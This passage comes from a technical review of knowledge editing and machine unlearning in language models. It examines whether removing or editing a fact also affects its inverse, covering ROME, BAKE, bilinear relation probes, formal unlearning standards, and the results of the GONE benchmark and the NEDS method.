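Here $\mathcal{L}$ is ROME's objective. $\mathcal{L}_1$ measures how far the head plus the forward relation is from the new tail, and $\mathcal{L}_2$ measures how far the new tail plus the inverse relation is from the head. $\mathcal{L}_3$ and $\mathcal{L}_4$ are the same distances for the old tail, with a minus sign so that the optimisation makes them larger. $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the strength of each part.

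BIRD improved only slightly on ROME. Across four models and both parts of the benchmark, it scored between 1 and 3 percentage points higher on yes/no questions. On open questions, it scored between half a point lower and a tenth of a point higher. The results in the later version no longer include BIRD.

The toy memory suggests why BIRD helped so little. BIRD changes the value but still stores it under the key for the head, so the edit adds $v h^\top$ for some vector $v$. For the new tail, this contributes $v(h^\top t')$, which is zero for any $v$ because $h^\top t' = 0$. If England and Paris have nearly unrelated keys, no value stored under Paris can change the answer for England much.

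A second key should work better. Guo, Mao and Guo (2026), in *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models*, tested this on LLaDA-8B and Dream-7B, which generate text by filling in blanks. They used BAKE and measured three kinds of edit. One stored the fact under the head only. Another also stored it in reverse under the new tail. The most elaborate one did both but averaged the keys over many versions of the statement, some with words of the relation hidden, so that the edit would respond to other wordings. The scores on open reverse questions, in per cent, were as follows:

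| Edit | LLaDA-8B | Dream-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.35 | 20.26 |
| Forward only | 22.52 | 20.13 |
| Forward and reverse | 42.03 | 72.97 |
| Forward and reverse, averaged over versions | 63.24 | 83.57 |

The baselines are above zero because the unedited models already preferred some of the desired answers. Forward edits succeeded about 95 per cent of the time in both models but didn't change the results on the open reverse questions. Filling blanks during training can help a model learn to answer in both directions, but it doesn't make a later change to one direction spread to the other. This agrees with the one-layer analysis by Jeon and colleagues, in which the two directions have separate entries.

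Guo and colleagues also measured how much of an edit a question sets off. If $\bar{k}$ is the average key under which they stored the fact, and $k$ is the key that a new question produces, the share is

$$\alpha(k) = \frac{\bar{k}^\top C^{-1} k}{\bar{k}^\top C^{-1} \bar{k}}.$$

In the toy memory, the share of an edit that a question sets off is the dot product of $h$ with the question's vector, which is 0 for the inverse. In LLaDA, across 1,000 edits, open reverse questions set off an average of 0.08 of the edit when it had only a forward key. This rose to 0.56 when the edit also had a reverse key, and to 0.61 with averaging over versions. Paraphrases of the forward question set off about 0.61 or 0.62 of the edit in all three cases. The keys for the two directions therefore overlap only slightly in a real model.

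The same experiment supports the suspicion about yes/no questions. Editing only the forward direction raised the yes/no score by 8 points for LLaDA and 14 points for Dream, while the open score barely changed.

### Models that can read a relation backwards

Some models seem to behave like the shared matrix. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Bilinear Representation Mitigates Reversal Curse and Enables Consistent Model Editing*, trained next-word models with about 206 million parameters from scratch, using only the relations within 1,000 invented families of ten people. The text was a list of bare statements such as "Emily Scott Wall husband Curtis Scott Wall". It gave all 36 facts, covering eight relations, for half the families and left out everyone's father and mother for the rest. The models could work out the missing parents from facts about sons, daughters and spouses, but only if they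 had learned from the complete families how these relations fit together.

Whether they did so depended on weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero during training and discourages a network from memorising each fact separately. Kim and colleagues trained 27 models, three from different random starts at each of nine levels of weight decay. All of them learned the training text perfectly. With weight decay below 1, every model did badly on the missing parents. At higher levels, some models still failed, while others got almost all of the missing parents right.

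The researchers then looked for a difference inside the models. They took the internal vectors for two names, $s$ and $o$, from the same layer, and for each relation $r$ they fitted a matrix $M_r$ so that the number

$$s^\top M_r\, o$$

was close to 1 for true facts and close to 0 for false ones. This is called a *bilinear* score, because it is linear in each of the two vectors. It can also be written as $o^\top M_r^\top s$, so the transposed matrix scores the inverse relation, just as $M^\top$ does in the toy memory.

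They fitted the matrices on 125 families and tested them on 125 others. Accuracy rose above 95 per cent in the middle layers of the models that could infer the missing parents, but stayed low in the models that could not, often near the one third expected from guessing. Two simpler methods, which treated a relation as a linear map from one name to the other or as a fixed shift between them, failed for most relations in both groups. The transposed matrices also worked in the successful models. For example, the transpose of the "husband" matrix identified wives, and the transpose of the "sister" matrix identified brothers.

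Finally, the researchers made 50 edits per model. Each edit gave a woman a new husband from the same family by fine-tuning one layer's output weights on that single statement. Models with and without the bilinear structure learned the new husband almost perfectly. The researchers then checked whether the model now named the woman as his wife, named him as the father of her children, and named the children as his. The models with the bilinear structure mostly carried the change over to these related facts, and the others almost never did. A model's best probe accuracy predicted its best average score on these facts with an $R^2$ of 0.939, where 1 would be a perfect fit.

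That correlation is weaker evidence than it sounds, because many of the models fell into two groups, and a line between two clusters tends to fit well. It also doesn't show that the structure causes edits to spread, since strong weight decay might produce both. The matrices $M_r$ are the researchers' description of the models' activity, not weights that someone could find and delete. Kim and colleagues suggest that certain attention heads perform the corresponding computation, but they did not test this.

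The result shows that a next-word model can learn relations in a form that lets a change in one direction reach the other, but not that ordinary pretrained models do. The models in this experiment were trained on clean statements in a fixed format, which is far tidier than real text. The data included 500 complete families to demonstrate every inverse, and the researchers shuffled each family's statements into 1,000 different orders. The runs with a weight decay of 0.1, a common setting for large models, all failed. Kim and colleagues leave the question open for large models and think it unlikely that one structure covers all their knowledge. The BAKE results on LLaMA suggest that, for the relations in that benchmark, either such a structure doesn't exist or the editing methods can't reach it.

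In the invented families, a mother's husband is also always the father of her children. With real people, an edit that spread in this way would cause the model to misidentify every stepfather as the father of his stepchildren.

### Replacing a fact and removing one

BAKE's reverse question about England tests for a link that did not exist before the edit. Unlearning instead removes an existing answer, so the matching question would be whether a model that has stopped completing "Paris is the capital of" with "France" still completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris". Neither BAKE nor the family experiment tests this. In the family experiment, all the facts that Kim and colleagues expected to change involve the new husband, and they did not report whether the old husband still had a wife.

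In the toy memory, answering one question would also answer the other, but in a pretrained model the old inverse has support from the training data that the new one lacks. That data probably includes "The capital of France is Paris" many times and almost no text in which Paris is the capital of England. Large models can often use such support, as GPT-5 did on most of the reversed questions from Calderon and colleagues. So an edit's failure to create a reverse link doesn't by itself show how easily a change of the same size would break one that pretraining built from both directions. If anything, the old inverse should be harder to change.

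Unlearning can also change more of a model than an edit does. ROME changes one layer and is designed to leave other facts intact. Gradient ascent often changes all the weights, trains on a whole forget set, and has no new answer to learn, so it has no clear point at which to stop. It may destroy the inverse through general damage to the model, as KN seems to have done on a smaller scale. In that case, the loss of the inverse would not be evidence that the two directions share storage, and the model would have to be tested on the retain set to see whether it had lost other knowledge too.

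Existing edits could provide some of the missing evidence. A researcher could apply a BAKE edit to Paris and measure the probability that the model completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris" before and after the edit. A large drop, with other capitals unaffected, would mean that changing the forward fact had also weakened its old inverse. An unchanged probability would be direct evidence that the inverse can survive a targeted change to the forward fact, although the edit would have replaced an answer rather than removed one.

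## Whether forgetting a fact should include its inverse

Whether a surviving inverse answer means that unlearning has failed depends on the goal of the unlearning. Under the *retraining standard*, the model should behave as if it had never trained on the forget set. Under the *information standard*, its weights should carry no information about the answer. Under the *scope standard*, it should lose the fact that somebody asked to have removed, in whatever form people ask about it. (Wu and colleagues set a stricter goal, that nobody can deduce the fact from anything the model still knows.)

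### The retraining standard

Triantafillou and colleagues give the usual formal definition. Let $\mathcal{A}(D)$ be the weights that come from training on data $D$, let $F$ be the forget set, and let $\mathcal{U}$ be the unlearning procedure. Training and unlearning both involve chance, so each can produce many different sets of weights. The procedure meets the standard if, for every collection $R$ of possible weights,

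$$\Pr[\mathcal{A}(D \setminus F) \in R] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[\mathcal{U}(\mathcal{A}(D), F, D) \in R] + \delta,$$

and the same holds with the two probabilities swapped. With $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ at zero, nobody could tell an unlearned model from a retrained one. Larger values allow more difference.

Whether the inverse should be forgotten then depends on which documents are in $F$. If $F$ is a single web page that gives Curie's birthplace, a model retrained without that page would still be trained on many other documents that mention it. It would answer both the forward and the inverse question, so the unlearned model should too. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, accept this consequence for any fact that remains in the retained data. They argue that a developer who still wants the model not to answer has a different goal and should not call it unlearning.

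Suppose instead that $F$ contains every document that states the fact forwards and none that states it in reverse. Triantafillou and colleagues use a quantity called cross-influence, which measures how much training on one example $i$ helps a model $f$ with another example $j$:

$$\Pr_{f \sim \mathcal{A}(D)}[f(x_j) = y_j] \;-\; \Pr_{f \sim \mathcal{A}(D \setminus \{x_i\})}[f(x_j) = y_j].$$

The reversal curse suggests that training an ordinary next-word model on documents stating "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw" has little effect on its answers to the inverse question, "Who was born in Warsaw?" Retraining without those documents would then leave the inverse answers almost unchanged, so under the retraining standard, an unlearning method that made the model worse at the inverse question would have removed too much. However, the evidence for such a small effect comes mostly from invented facts,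 and the effect would be larger in a model that had learned to read relations in both directions.

The retraining standard can require a model to recover an answer. If the forget set consisted of false pages that placed Curie's birth in Kraków, the model would have to go back to saying "Warsaw", as it would have done without those pages, rather than merely stop saying "Kraków". Rezaei, Chandu and colleagues (2025) test for this kind of recovery in *RESTOR* and find that some algorithms forget the unwanted material without recovering what the model would otherwise have known.

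### Unlearning and untraining

Triantafillou and colleagues think the word "unlearning" covers two problems. They use *untraining* for removing the effect of the particular examples in the forget set, which is what the definition above describes. They would reserve *unlearning* for removing a whole concept or behaviour when the forget set contains only some examples of it. Unlearning in this sense is judged against $\mathcal{A}(D \setminus F^{\text{full}})$, a model trained without any example of the concept. The two goals are the same if the forget set contains every example.

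They illustrate the difference between untraining and unlearning with a model that classifies shapes. The forget set contains two circles and a star, and the retained data has many other circles but few other stars. After untraining, the model still recognises the two circles, because it can learn about circles from the retained ones, but it gets the star wrong. After unlearning, it fails on all circles and stars.

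In this sense, unlearning the Curie triple includes the inverse only if the concept does. If the concept is "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw", then $F^{\text{full}}$ contains sentences in both directions, and unlearning should remove the inverse too. If it is "being able to say where Marie Curie was born", there is a case for removing only the forward sentences. Triantafillou and colleagues note that a partial forget set does not determine which concept it represents. We therefore can't tell from a forget set of forward questions alone whether the inverse was part of the target.

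Researchers had found that models treated with gradient ascent or NPO stop producing the target text but still express the unwanted knowledge in other words. Triantafillou and colleagues ask whether this is really a failure of NPO, since nobody had said whether it was supposed to suppress the text or remove the knowledge. The same question arises when a fact's inverse survives unlearning.

### The order of earlier training

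A retrained reference is harder to pin down when a model learned its material in stages. Yu, He and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, compared models that had trained on the same data in different orders. They began with linear regression, where the effect is easy to calculate. If $\Delta\theta_0$ is the difference between two models' weights before unlearning, then after $t$ steps of gradient ascent it is

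$$\Delta\theta_t = \left(I + \tfrac{2\eta}{k} X_U^\top X_U\right)^{t} \Delta\theta_0,$$

where $X_U$ holds the $k$ inputs of the forget set and $\eta$ is the step size. Each step enlarges the part of the difference that lies along those inputs. The two models' predictions therefore move apart exponentially, and after enough steps they cannot both match the same retrained reference.

The experiments with language models are more informative, because the differences appeared within a few steps. Yu and colleagues put five Llama and Qwen models, with roughly 1 to 14 billion parameters, through four rounds of fine-tuning. One round taught the models to refuse unsafe requests, and only the position of that round varied between runs. They then applied unlearning to the refusals. On the 8-billion-parameter Llama, gradient ascent lowered the average log-probability of a refusal by 14.9 when the model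 had learned refusals first, but by only 2.9 when it had learned them last. The pattern was similar in nearly all the other cases.

A smaller experiment is more directly relevant to the inverse. Yu and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on two differently worded unsafe answers and a refusal for each of 40 prompts, repeating the training in six different orders. They then used gradient ascent on one of the two wordings. In four of the orders, only that wording became less likely. In the other two, the alternative wording did too, which they call deep forgetting. (Wu and colleagues use "deep" for a different goal.) The data and method were the same each time, so the training order affected whether forgetting spread to an equivalent answer.

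The experiments did not test inverse questions. But results for rewordings of the same answer depend on the model's training history, and results for inverses probably do too, because an inverse is further from the training target. If so, a result from one model may not carry over to another that learned the same facts in a different order. The theorem and the experiments cover only methods that use gradients from the forget set alone. Many methods also train on a retain set, which might reduce this dependence.

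### The information standard

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, define removal without reference to any documents. Let $Y$ be the answer to a question, treated as a random variable, and let $\theta$ be the weights after training, which depend on $Y$. Unlearning has fully removed the information if

$$I(\mathcal{U}(\theta); Y) = 0,$$

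where $I$ is *mutual information*, the amount that knowing one variable tells you about the other. Their example is the founding of the World Health Organization in 1948. If the true year were 1949 instead, the weights after unlearning should not be predictably different.

For the Curie triple, $Y$ is her birthplace, and the comparison is with a world in which she was born in, say, Kraków and people wrote about her accordingly. Let $A_q$ be the model's answer to any question $q$. The answer can depend on $Y$ only through the weights, as long as the question itself doesn't give the birthplace away, so a standard result called the data-processing inequality gives

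$$I(A_q; Y) \le I(\mathcal{U}(\theta); Y) = 0.$$

This holds for every $q$, including inverse questions, multiple-choice questions and questions in another language. A surviving inverse breaks the condition. A model that links Warsaw to Marie Curie would have linked Kraków to her in the other world, so its answer to "Which famous physicist was born in Warsaw?" depends on $Y$. If the only candidates were Warsaw and Kraków, and they were equally likely, a reliable answer to the inverse question would reveal as much about the birthplace as any answer to the forward question could.

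The condition is too strict for guessable facts. A model that knows Curie grew up in Warsaw might well guess that she was born there, even if her birthplace had been completely removed from the model. Deeb and Roger therefore restrict the definition to questions whose answers are practically impossible to guess, such as the choice between 1948 and 1949.

Golatkar, Achille and Soatto (2019), in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Net*, had dealt with guessing in another way. They worked on image classifiers, and pointed out that anyone can infer that a forget set of face photographs probably shows people with two eyes. They count only the information that the weights reveal beyond what the retained data implies. If $S$ is the unlearning step and $f$ is any way of reading something out of the weights $w$, they prove that

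$$I(Y; f(S(w))) \le \mathbb{E}_{F}\left[\mathrm{KL}\big(P(f(S(w)) \mid D)\,\|\,P(f(S_0(w)) \mid D \setminus F)\big)\right].$$

Here $Y$ is a property of the forget set, $S_0$ is a comparison step that does not use the forget set, and KL measures how far apart two distributions are. If the unlearned weights have the same distribution as retrained ones, the right-hand side is zero for every $f$. Questions in either direction therefore extract no further information about the forget set from a model that meets the retraining standard exactly. The converse is false, because replacing all the weights with a constant would also remove the information, along with everything else the model had learned.

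The earlier conclusion that the inverse may survive retraining still holds when the retained documents are fixed, as they are in Golatkar and colleagues' version, which varies only the forget set. If a retained page says "Warsaw was the birthplace of Marie Curie", the inverse answer can come from that page and does not count as a leak. In Deeb and Roger's example, the fact itself changes, and presumably so does every document that mentions it, so the inverse answer is a leak wherever the model learned it. "Information standard" here means Deeb and Roger's version, because Golatkar and colleagues' version is closer to the retraining standard.

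Nobody can compute this mutual information directly for a large language model. Deeb and Roger estimate it with an attack. They unlearn a set of independent facts, retrain the model on some of them, and check whether it can now answer questions about the others. Because the facts are independent, the retraining could not have taught the model those answers, so they must still have been in the weights. For facts learned in pretraining, the attack recovered at least 88 per cent of the original accuracy with every unlearning method they tested, provided the unlearning had done little damage to other knowledge. A similar attack could retrain a model on the inverses of some forgotten facts and test it on the inverses of the rest. A failed attack would be weaker evidence than a successful one, since a better attack might still work.

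Some audits take $Y$ to be a text's membership in the forget set rather than the answer to a question. Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026), in *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, trained simple classifiers on the internal activations of unlearned models and found that these could still identify which texts belonged to the forget set. A model's activations might reveal that a sentence about Curie's birth was in the forget set even if the model can't supply "Warsaw". The model might also supply "Warsaw" without any sign of which document it came from.

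### The scope standard

Wang and colleagues base what a model should forget on what a person requesting removal would expect. Their "unlearning scope" contains paraphrases of the target question, other names for its subject, reversed relations and questions one step of reasoning away. On this view, a model that has unlearned Curie's birthplace should not connect her with Warsaw when asked about the city.

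The argument for including the inverse is that people ask for the removal of a fact, not a sentence, and the inverse expresses the same fact. Dahal and colleagues make this fairly explicit by defining the target as a triple. They want to preserve nearby facts that are unrelated to that triple, and the inverse would not count as one of these because it expresses the same triple.

Yoon and colleagues object that a request to forget a fact has no clear boundary. If a model must forget that Paris is the capital of France, they ask, should it also avoid saying that the Eiffel Tower is in the capital of France? The training data doesn't settle this, so any answer is a policy choice. This is a difficulty for entailed facts, but much less of one for a true inverse. The Eiffel Tower statement reveals something about Paris only when combined with a second fact, where the tower stands, while "The capital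 of France is Paris" reveals the forgotten fact by itself. Relations such as "mother" and "child", where the reversed fact is slightly weaker, fall in between.

Wang and colleagues don't apply their own scope consistently. Their formal objective is for the unlearned model to match one that never trained on the forget set, but they measure the match only on the original questions and paraphrases, not on reversed questions. If the retained data includes the sentence "Warsaw was the birthplace of Marie Curie", a model that never trained on the forget set would answer the inverse question correctly, while their scope requires the unlearned model to fail.

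### Facts that the retained data also contains

Jiang, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *From Chaos to Clarity*, argue that a model should keep knowledge found in both the forget set and the retain set, and that a test shouldn't penalise it for doing so. Their framework, LUCID, extracts triples from both sets of documents, removes from the forget list any triple also in the retain list, and has a language model write questions about the remaining forget triples.

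LUCID was applied to MUSE, a benchmark whose forget sets come from BBC news articles and the Harry Potter books. Removing the shared facts cut the news list from 24,763 facts to 16,912 and the books list from 41,123 to 27,254, about a third in each case. The reported counts for the news articles imply that the unlearned models fully reproduced the expected answer on 17 to 24 per cent of the questions about shared facts, but on only 5 to 7 per cent of the others. A test that includes the shared facts therefore makes unlearning look less complete. The lists are rough, since a manual check found only 76 per cent of the extracted news facts and 61 per cent of the book facts accurate.

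A defender of the scope standard could reply that a second copy of a fact is no reason to keep it. If someone wants a fact removed, the developer should have put any retained page that states it in the forget set. Otherwise the outcome depends on how thoroughly the developer searched. When the request is about a fact, this reply seems right to the extent that the person is entitled to have the fact removed everywhere. It does not apply when the complaint was only about another document and the developer may freely use the retained page.

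LUCID also misses inverses because it looks for exact matches. Suppose a forget document yields (Marie Curie, place of birth, Warsaw) and a retained one yields (Warsaw, birthplace of, Marie Curie). These state the same fact, but LUCID would not match them, so the forward question would stay in the test. Jiang and colleagues describe the matching step as an approximation. One could fix this mismatch by rewriting all inverse relations in a single direction before comparing the lists.

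That repair would suit someone who thinks of knowledge as facts, but it might move the test further from the retraining standard. A next-word model retrained only on "Warsaw was the birthplace of Marie Curie" might well fail the forward question. With exact matching, that question would stay in the test and the tested model would be supposed to fail it, as the retrained model might.

### Two requests

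Suppose a living person asks a company to make its model forget her home address. The company removes her own web page but misses a directory sorted by street, which gives her name after the address. Separately, a publisher withdraws permission to use one biography of Marie Curie, and the company removes it. In both cases the model still answers the inverse question. The verdicts on that answer are:

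| Standard | Home address, directory missed | One biography withdrawn |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining | Acceptable, because the directory teaches it | Correct, because other books teach it |
| Information | Failure | Failure, if the target is Curie's birthplace |
| Scope | Failure | Failure, if the target is every fact in the book |

For the address, the retraining verdict is hard to defend, because strangers can still use the model to find out who lives there. If the company had also found the directory, all three standards would have required removing the inverse. For the biography, the other two verdicts are strange, because the publisher has no claim on Curie's birthplace. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) explains that American copyright law protects the way an author expresses facts, not the facts themselves. An information test could still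 be useful here if it tested for the book's wording instead.

Privacy requests differ in what they require, though. Triantafillou and colleagues class the deletion of a user's data as untraining, which fits a request from someone who objects to the use of particular records. Bogen and colleagues note that if the problem is a lack of consent, removing the data may be enough, even if the model can still infer things about the person from data that others agreed to share. They treat removing training data and suppressing outputs as separate goals, neither of which guarantees the other. *Unlearning at Scale* (2025), which describes exact deletion in language models, also separates the state of the weights from the model's behaviour.

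European law has a precedent for removing only one direction. Bogen and colleagues cite a 2019 ruling by the Court of Justice of the European Union on the links Google shows when somebody searches for a person's name. The ruling did not necessarily require Google to delete the underlying data, and its wording would not cover a search for a street that led to the same page. It is unclear whether courts would treat a language model like a search engine.

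Scores on inverse questions therefore mean little unless researchers state the standard they are using. Where a retrained reference model is too expensive, Yoon and colleagues would accept a substitute, such as a copy of the model saved before it saw the forget set, if researchers explain what it stands for. Without a retrained model or a substitute, a score can show that an inverse answer survived, but not whether a retrained model would also have given it.

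## Inverse questions about facts learned in pretraining

Retraining a model without a fact it learned in pretraining is impractical, so tests on such facts have no retrained reference and their results bear mainly on the scope standard. The most detailed of these tests is GONE, a benchmark that Dahal and colleagues published in March 2026. It builds on a workshop paper, *How Well Do LLMs Unlearn Facts?*, in which two of them, Dahal and Xiong, objected that existing methods treated knowledge only as separate sentences.

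*RWKU* (Jin, Cao and colleagues, 2024) included such questions before GONE, although Dahal and colleagues describe GONE as the first benchmark to do so. RWKU tests whether models have forgotten 200 famous people, using nine kinds of adversarial question. One kind, the "reverse query", gives information about the person and asks for the name. After unlearning on LLaMA-3 8B, reverse queries were among the four kinds that still drew out supposedly forgotten knowledge effectively.

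In RWKU, though, the model is meant to forget everything about a person. It trains on passages about that person, which can state a fact in either order. If it still answers a reverse query, that is therefore weak evidence about the case GONE tests, where unlearning targets only one direction.

### How the benchmark works

Dahal and colleagues took their encyclopedic facts from Wikidata, using seven relations: capital, performer, headquarters, director, citizenship, producer and university attended. To select facts that had probably appeared in pretraining data, they required each entity to have at least 12 "sitelinks", which are links from its Wikidata entry to Wikipedia articles and similar pages.

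DeepSeek-V3, a language model, then wrote the questions from templates. Place of birth is not one of the relations to be forgotten, so the example here is a film. For the triple (Jaws, director, Steven Spielberg), the forward template requires a short question whose only correct answer is "Steven Spielberg", such as "Who directed Jaws?" Another template produces two paraphrases. The inverse template requires a question whose answer is "Jaws" and that doesn't contain the word, so "Which 1975 film about a shark did Steven Spielberg direct?" would qualify. Each type also has a fill-in-the-blank version, such as "Steven Spielberg directed [blank]".

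The retain questions cover a different property of the same head, for example who composed the music for Jaws. This is a sensible choice because a method that stopped the model from talking about Jaws at all would get a low locality score.

Dahal and colleagues next filtered the questions to keep facts the model could recall accurately, which left 110 inverse questions and 102 inverse statements for Wikidata. The filter evidently worked better for LLaMA-3-8B than for Mistral-7B, the other model in the study, since average recall on the inverse questions before any unlearning was 90 per cent for LLaMA and only 64 per cent for Mistral.

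Dahal and colleagues then trained the unlearning methods on the forward questions alone. For each trained method, they tried four learning rates and kept the one with the best harmonic mean of efficacy and locality.

### NEDS

Dahal and colleagues also proposed NEDS (Neighborhood-Expanded Distribution Shaping), which applies the NPO loss to the forward question and adds an "anchor" loss that preserves facts connected to the target in the graph. For the Jaws triple, a neighbour might be another fact about the film. They trained the model with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them.

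The case for anchoring rests on a short calculation. Let $z = \phi_\theta(x)$ be the model's internal representation of a question $x$, and let $\Delta\theta$ be the change that unlearning makes to the weights. To a first approximation, the representation of the forgotten question $x_i$ moves by $\Delta z_i = J_\theta(x_i)\,\Delta\theta$, where $J_\theta$ contains the derivatives of the representation with respect to the weights. For another question $x_j$,

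$$\Delta z_j \approx \Delta z_i + \big(J_\theta(x_j) - J_\theta(x_i)\big)\Delta\theta.$$

If the derivatives differ by at most $L$ times the distance between the two representations, it follows that

$$\|\Delta z_j\| \ge \|\Delta z_i\| - L\,\|z_j - z_i\|\,\|\Delta\theta\|.$$

Unlearning must therefore also change the answer probability for a question very close to the forgotten one, unless something in the training counteracts the change. Dahal and colleagues tested this on their retain questions. After unlearning, the average answer probability was 0.75 for the quarter most similar to the forgotten questions and 0.85 for the least similar quarter.

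The inequality constrains the inverse question only if it lies close to the forward one. Unlearning then has to disturb the inverse question's representation, although a representation can move without the model losing the answer. If the inverse lies further away, the right-hand side is negative and the inequality allows any result, including no change. The small overlap that Guo and colleagues measured between the keys for the two directions suggests that the inverse may often be far away, though they worked with other models. The NEDS objective does not directly target the inverse answer.

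### What the methods removed

These are the scores on the Wikidata questions. The forward and inverse columns show efficacy, so a higher number means the model forgot more. UL-DPO is Dahal and colleagues' version of preference training, and gradient descent is a baseline in their comparison.

| Method | LLaMA forward | LLaMA inverse | LLaMA locality | Mistral forward | Mistral inverse | Mistral locality |
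|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.074 | 0.096 | 0.728 | 0.253 | 0.364 | 0.653 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.235 | 0.236 | 0.746 | 0.985 | 0.322 | 0.834 |
| Gradient descent | 0.134 | 0.142 | 0.908 | 0.399 | 0.536 | 0.608 |
| NPO | 0.635 | 0.209 | 0.938 | 0.992 | 0.730 | 0.717 |
| UL-DPO | 0.628 | 0.366 | 0.783 | 0.833 | 0.598 | 0.725 |
| In-context unlearning | 1.000 | 0.679 | 0.273 | 0.981 | 0.532 | 0.606 |
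| AlphaEdit | 0.487 | 0.289 | 0.514 | 0.831 | 0.425 | 0.369 |
| WISE | 0.324 | 0.445 | 0.591 | 0.758 | 0.697 | 0.222 |
| NEDS | 1.000 | 0.725 | 0.698 | 1.000 | 0.562 | 0.839 |

Gradient ascent on Mistral is the clearest case. Forward efficacy rose from 0.253 to 0.985, meaning the model lost nearly all its forward answers. Inverse efficacy fell from 0.364 to 0.322, meaning the model remembered slightly more, though the difference is fewer than five questions out of 110. Locality rose, so the model had not broken down. The fill-in statements gave much the same result, with forward efficacy rising from 0.284 to 0.968 and inverse efficacy only from 0.304 to 0.396.

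The editing experiments had left open whether an old inverse survives a change to the forward fact. Here it mostly did. This fits the idea that a model stores the two directions separately, but it is also possible that gradient ascent suppressed the answer without erasing the link. Gradient ascent on "Who directed Jaws?" lowers the probability of "Steven Spielberg" as an answer, but the training never lowered the probability of "Jaws", which is the answer to the inverse question.

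On LLaMA, gradient ascent removed little in either direction, so NPO is a better test of whether unlearning a fact also removes its inverse. NPO raised forward efficacy to 0.635, but inverse efficacy rose only from 0.096 to 0.209.

NEDS did best on LLaMA, scoring 1.000 forward and 0.725 inverse with a small loss of locality. Dahal and colleagues write that it outperforms the other methods at erasing inverse and multi-step knowledge without a collapse in locality. For the inverse, that is true of LLaMA but not of Mistral, where NPO scored 0.730 and NEDS 0.562. NPO also scored higher on Mistral's fill-in statements, with 0.676 to NEDS's 0.527, though NEDS kept more of the model's other knowledge. NEDS's inverse score on Mistral is barely above the 0.536 of gradient descent, which removed little of the forward knowledge. Much of NEDS's apparent effect on Mistral's inverse answers could therefore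 be general disturbance from training.

On Mistral, NPO removed far more of the inverse than gradient ascent did and ended with lower locality. This is odd because NPO pushes the weights in the same direction and differs only in damping the updates. Dahal and colleagues chose the same learning rate for both, so one would expect NPO to have less effect beyond the targeted facts. Some other difference in the training runs may be responsible.

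On LLaMA, WISE was the only method that scored clearly higher on the inverse questions than on the forward ones. On Mistral, its inverse score was close to NPO's. But locality fell in both models, on Mistral from 0.653 to 0.222. A model that has lost two thirds of its answers to unrelated questions will lose many inverse answers too, so these scores don't show that WISE specifically removes the inverse.

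In the NEDS results, efficacy for both models was 1.000 on paraphrases and at least 0.999 on questions that need two or three steps of reasoning, but much lower on the inverse. This makes sense given how models seem to store facts. Paraphrases and multi-step questions both name the head, and the multi-step questions typically start from it and go through the forgotten link (from a film to its director to the director's country, for instance). Only the inverse question leaves the head out, so unlearning that takes effect when the model reads "Jaws" would affect the other questions but not the inverse.

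Dahal and colleagues also ran NEDS on RWKU, where scores are the percentage of knowledge that remains. NEDS reduced overall recall about the forgotten people from 79.6 to 50.9, while gradient ascent, also trained with LoRA, reduced it to 61.3. But NEDS also reduced recall about neighbouring topics from 90.7 to 57.7, while gradient ascent left it at 85.3. NPO with full fine-tuning had done better on both measures in Jin and colleagues' original tests, at 26.2 and 72.6. RWKU combines reverse queries with other adversarial questions in one score, on which NEDS (55.4) did slightly worse than training the model to refuse (53.2).

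### Adjusting for what the model knew before

Raw efficacy overstates how much of the inverse was forgotten because it includes questions the model got wrong before unlearning. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025) makes a similar point about unlearning in general. Models often know the facts in a forget set only partially or with uncertainty, so a test that treats those facts as fully known can overstate how much the models forgot.

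A simple correction is to subtract the starting score and divide by the room that was left:

$$F = \frac{E_{\text{after}} - E_{\text{before}}}{1 - E_{\text{before}}} = 1 - \frac{R_{\text{after}}}{R_{\text{before}}},$$

where $E$ is efficacy and $R = 1 - E$ is recall. $F$ is the share of the starting recall that unlearning removed. It is 0 if nothing changed and 1 if the model lost everything, and a negative value means that the model answered better than before. Applied to the scores above, it gives the following figures, in per cent:

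| Method | LLaMA forward | LLaMA inverse | Mistral forward | Mistral inverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 17 | 15 | 98 | −7 |
| Gradient descent | 6 | 5 | 20 | 27 |
| NPO | 61 | 13 | 99 | 58 |
| UL-DPO | 60 | 30 | 78 | 37 |
| In-context unlearning | 100 | 64 | 97 | 26 |
| AlphaEdit | 45 | 21 | 77 | 10 |
| WISE | 27 | 39 | 68 | 52 |
| NEDS | 100 | 70 | 100 | 31 |

The adjustment matters most for Mistral, which failed more than a third of the inverse test even before modification. It reduces NEDS's inverse score of 0.562 to a removal of 31 per cent, and AlphaEdit's score of 0.425 to 10 per cent, compared with 77 per cent in the forward direction.

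On LLaMA, gradient ascent removed about the same small share in both directions, so the method does not always produce the one-sided result seen on Mistral. That result may depend on the model or on how far the unlearning went.

Even with the correction, evaluators need to choose questions that each model can answer. When a model starts with low recall, the formula divides by a small number and magnifies any noise.

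### Why one combined score can hide the inverse

Dahal and colleagues summarise their results with a *knowledge connectivity score*. For a forgotten fact, let $\mathcal{N}_f$ be the set of paraphrases, inverse questions and multi-step questions around it. The score is the average recall over that set,

$$\mathrm{KCS} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{N}_f|}\sum_{p \in \mathcal{N}_f} \text{ROUGE-L recall}\big(\hat{y}(p), y\big),$$

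where $\hat{y}(p)$ is the model's answer to question $p$ and $y$ is the correct one. They report how far it falls during unlearning, which was 0.18 for NPO and 0.52 for NEDS, and interpret a large fall as deep erasure.

An average over such different questions can drop sharply even if the score on the inverse questions doesn't change. If the three types counted equally, gradient ascent on Mistral would lower the average by 0.29, even though the model answered the inverse questions slightly better than before. Most of that drop comes from the paraphrases.

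The average fall of 0.52 for NEDS is also hard to reconcile with the other results. Its recall on LLaMA fell by at least 0.59 on every type of question and statement around the target, so no weighting of those types could give 0.52. That number presumably comes from a different set of questions or a different run.

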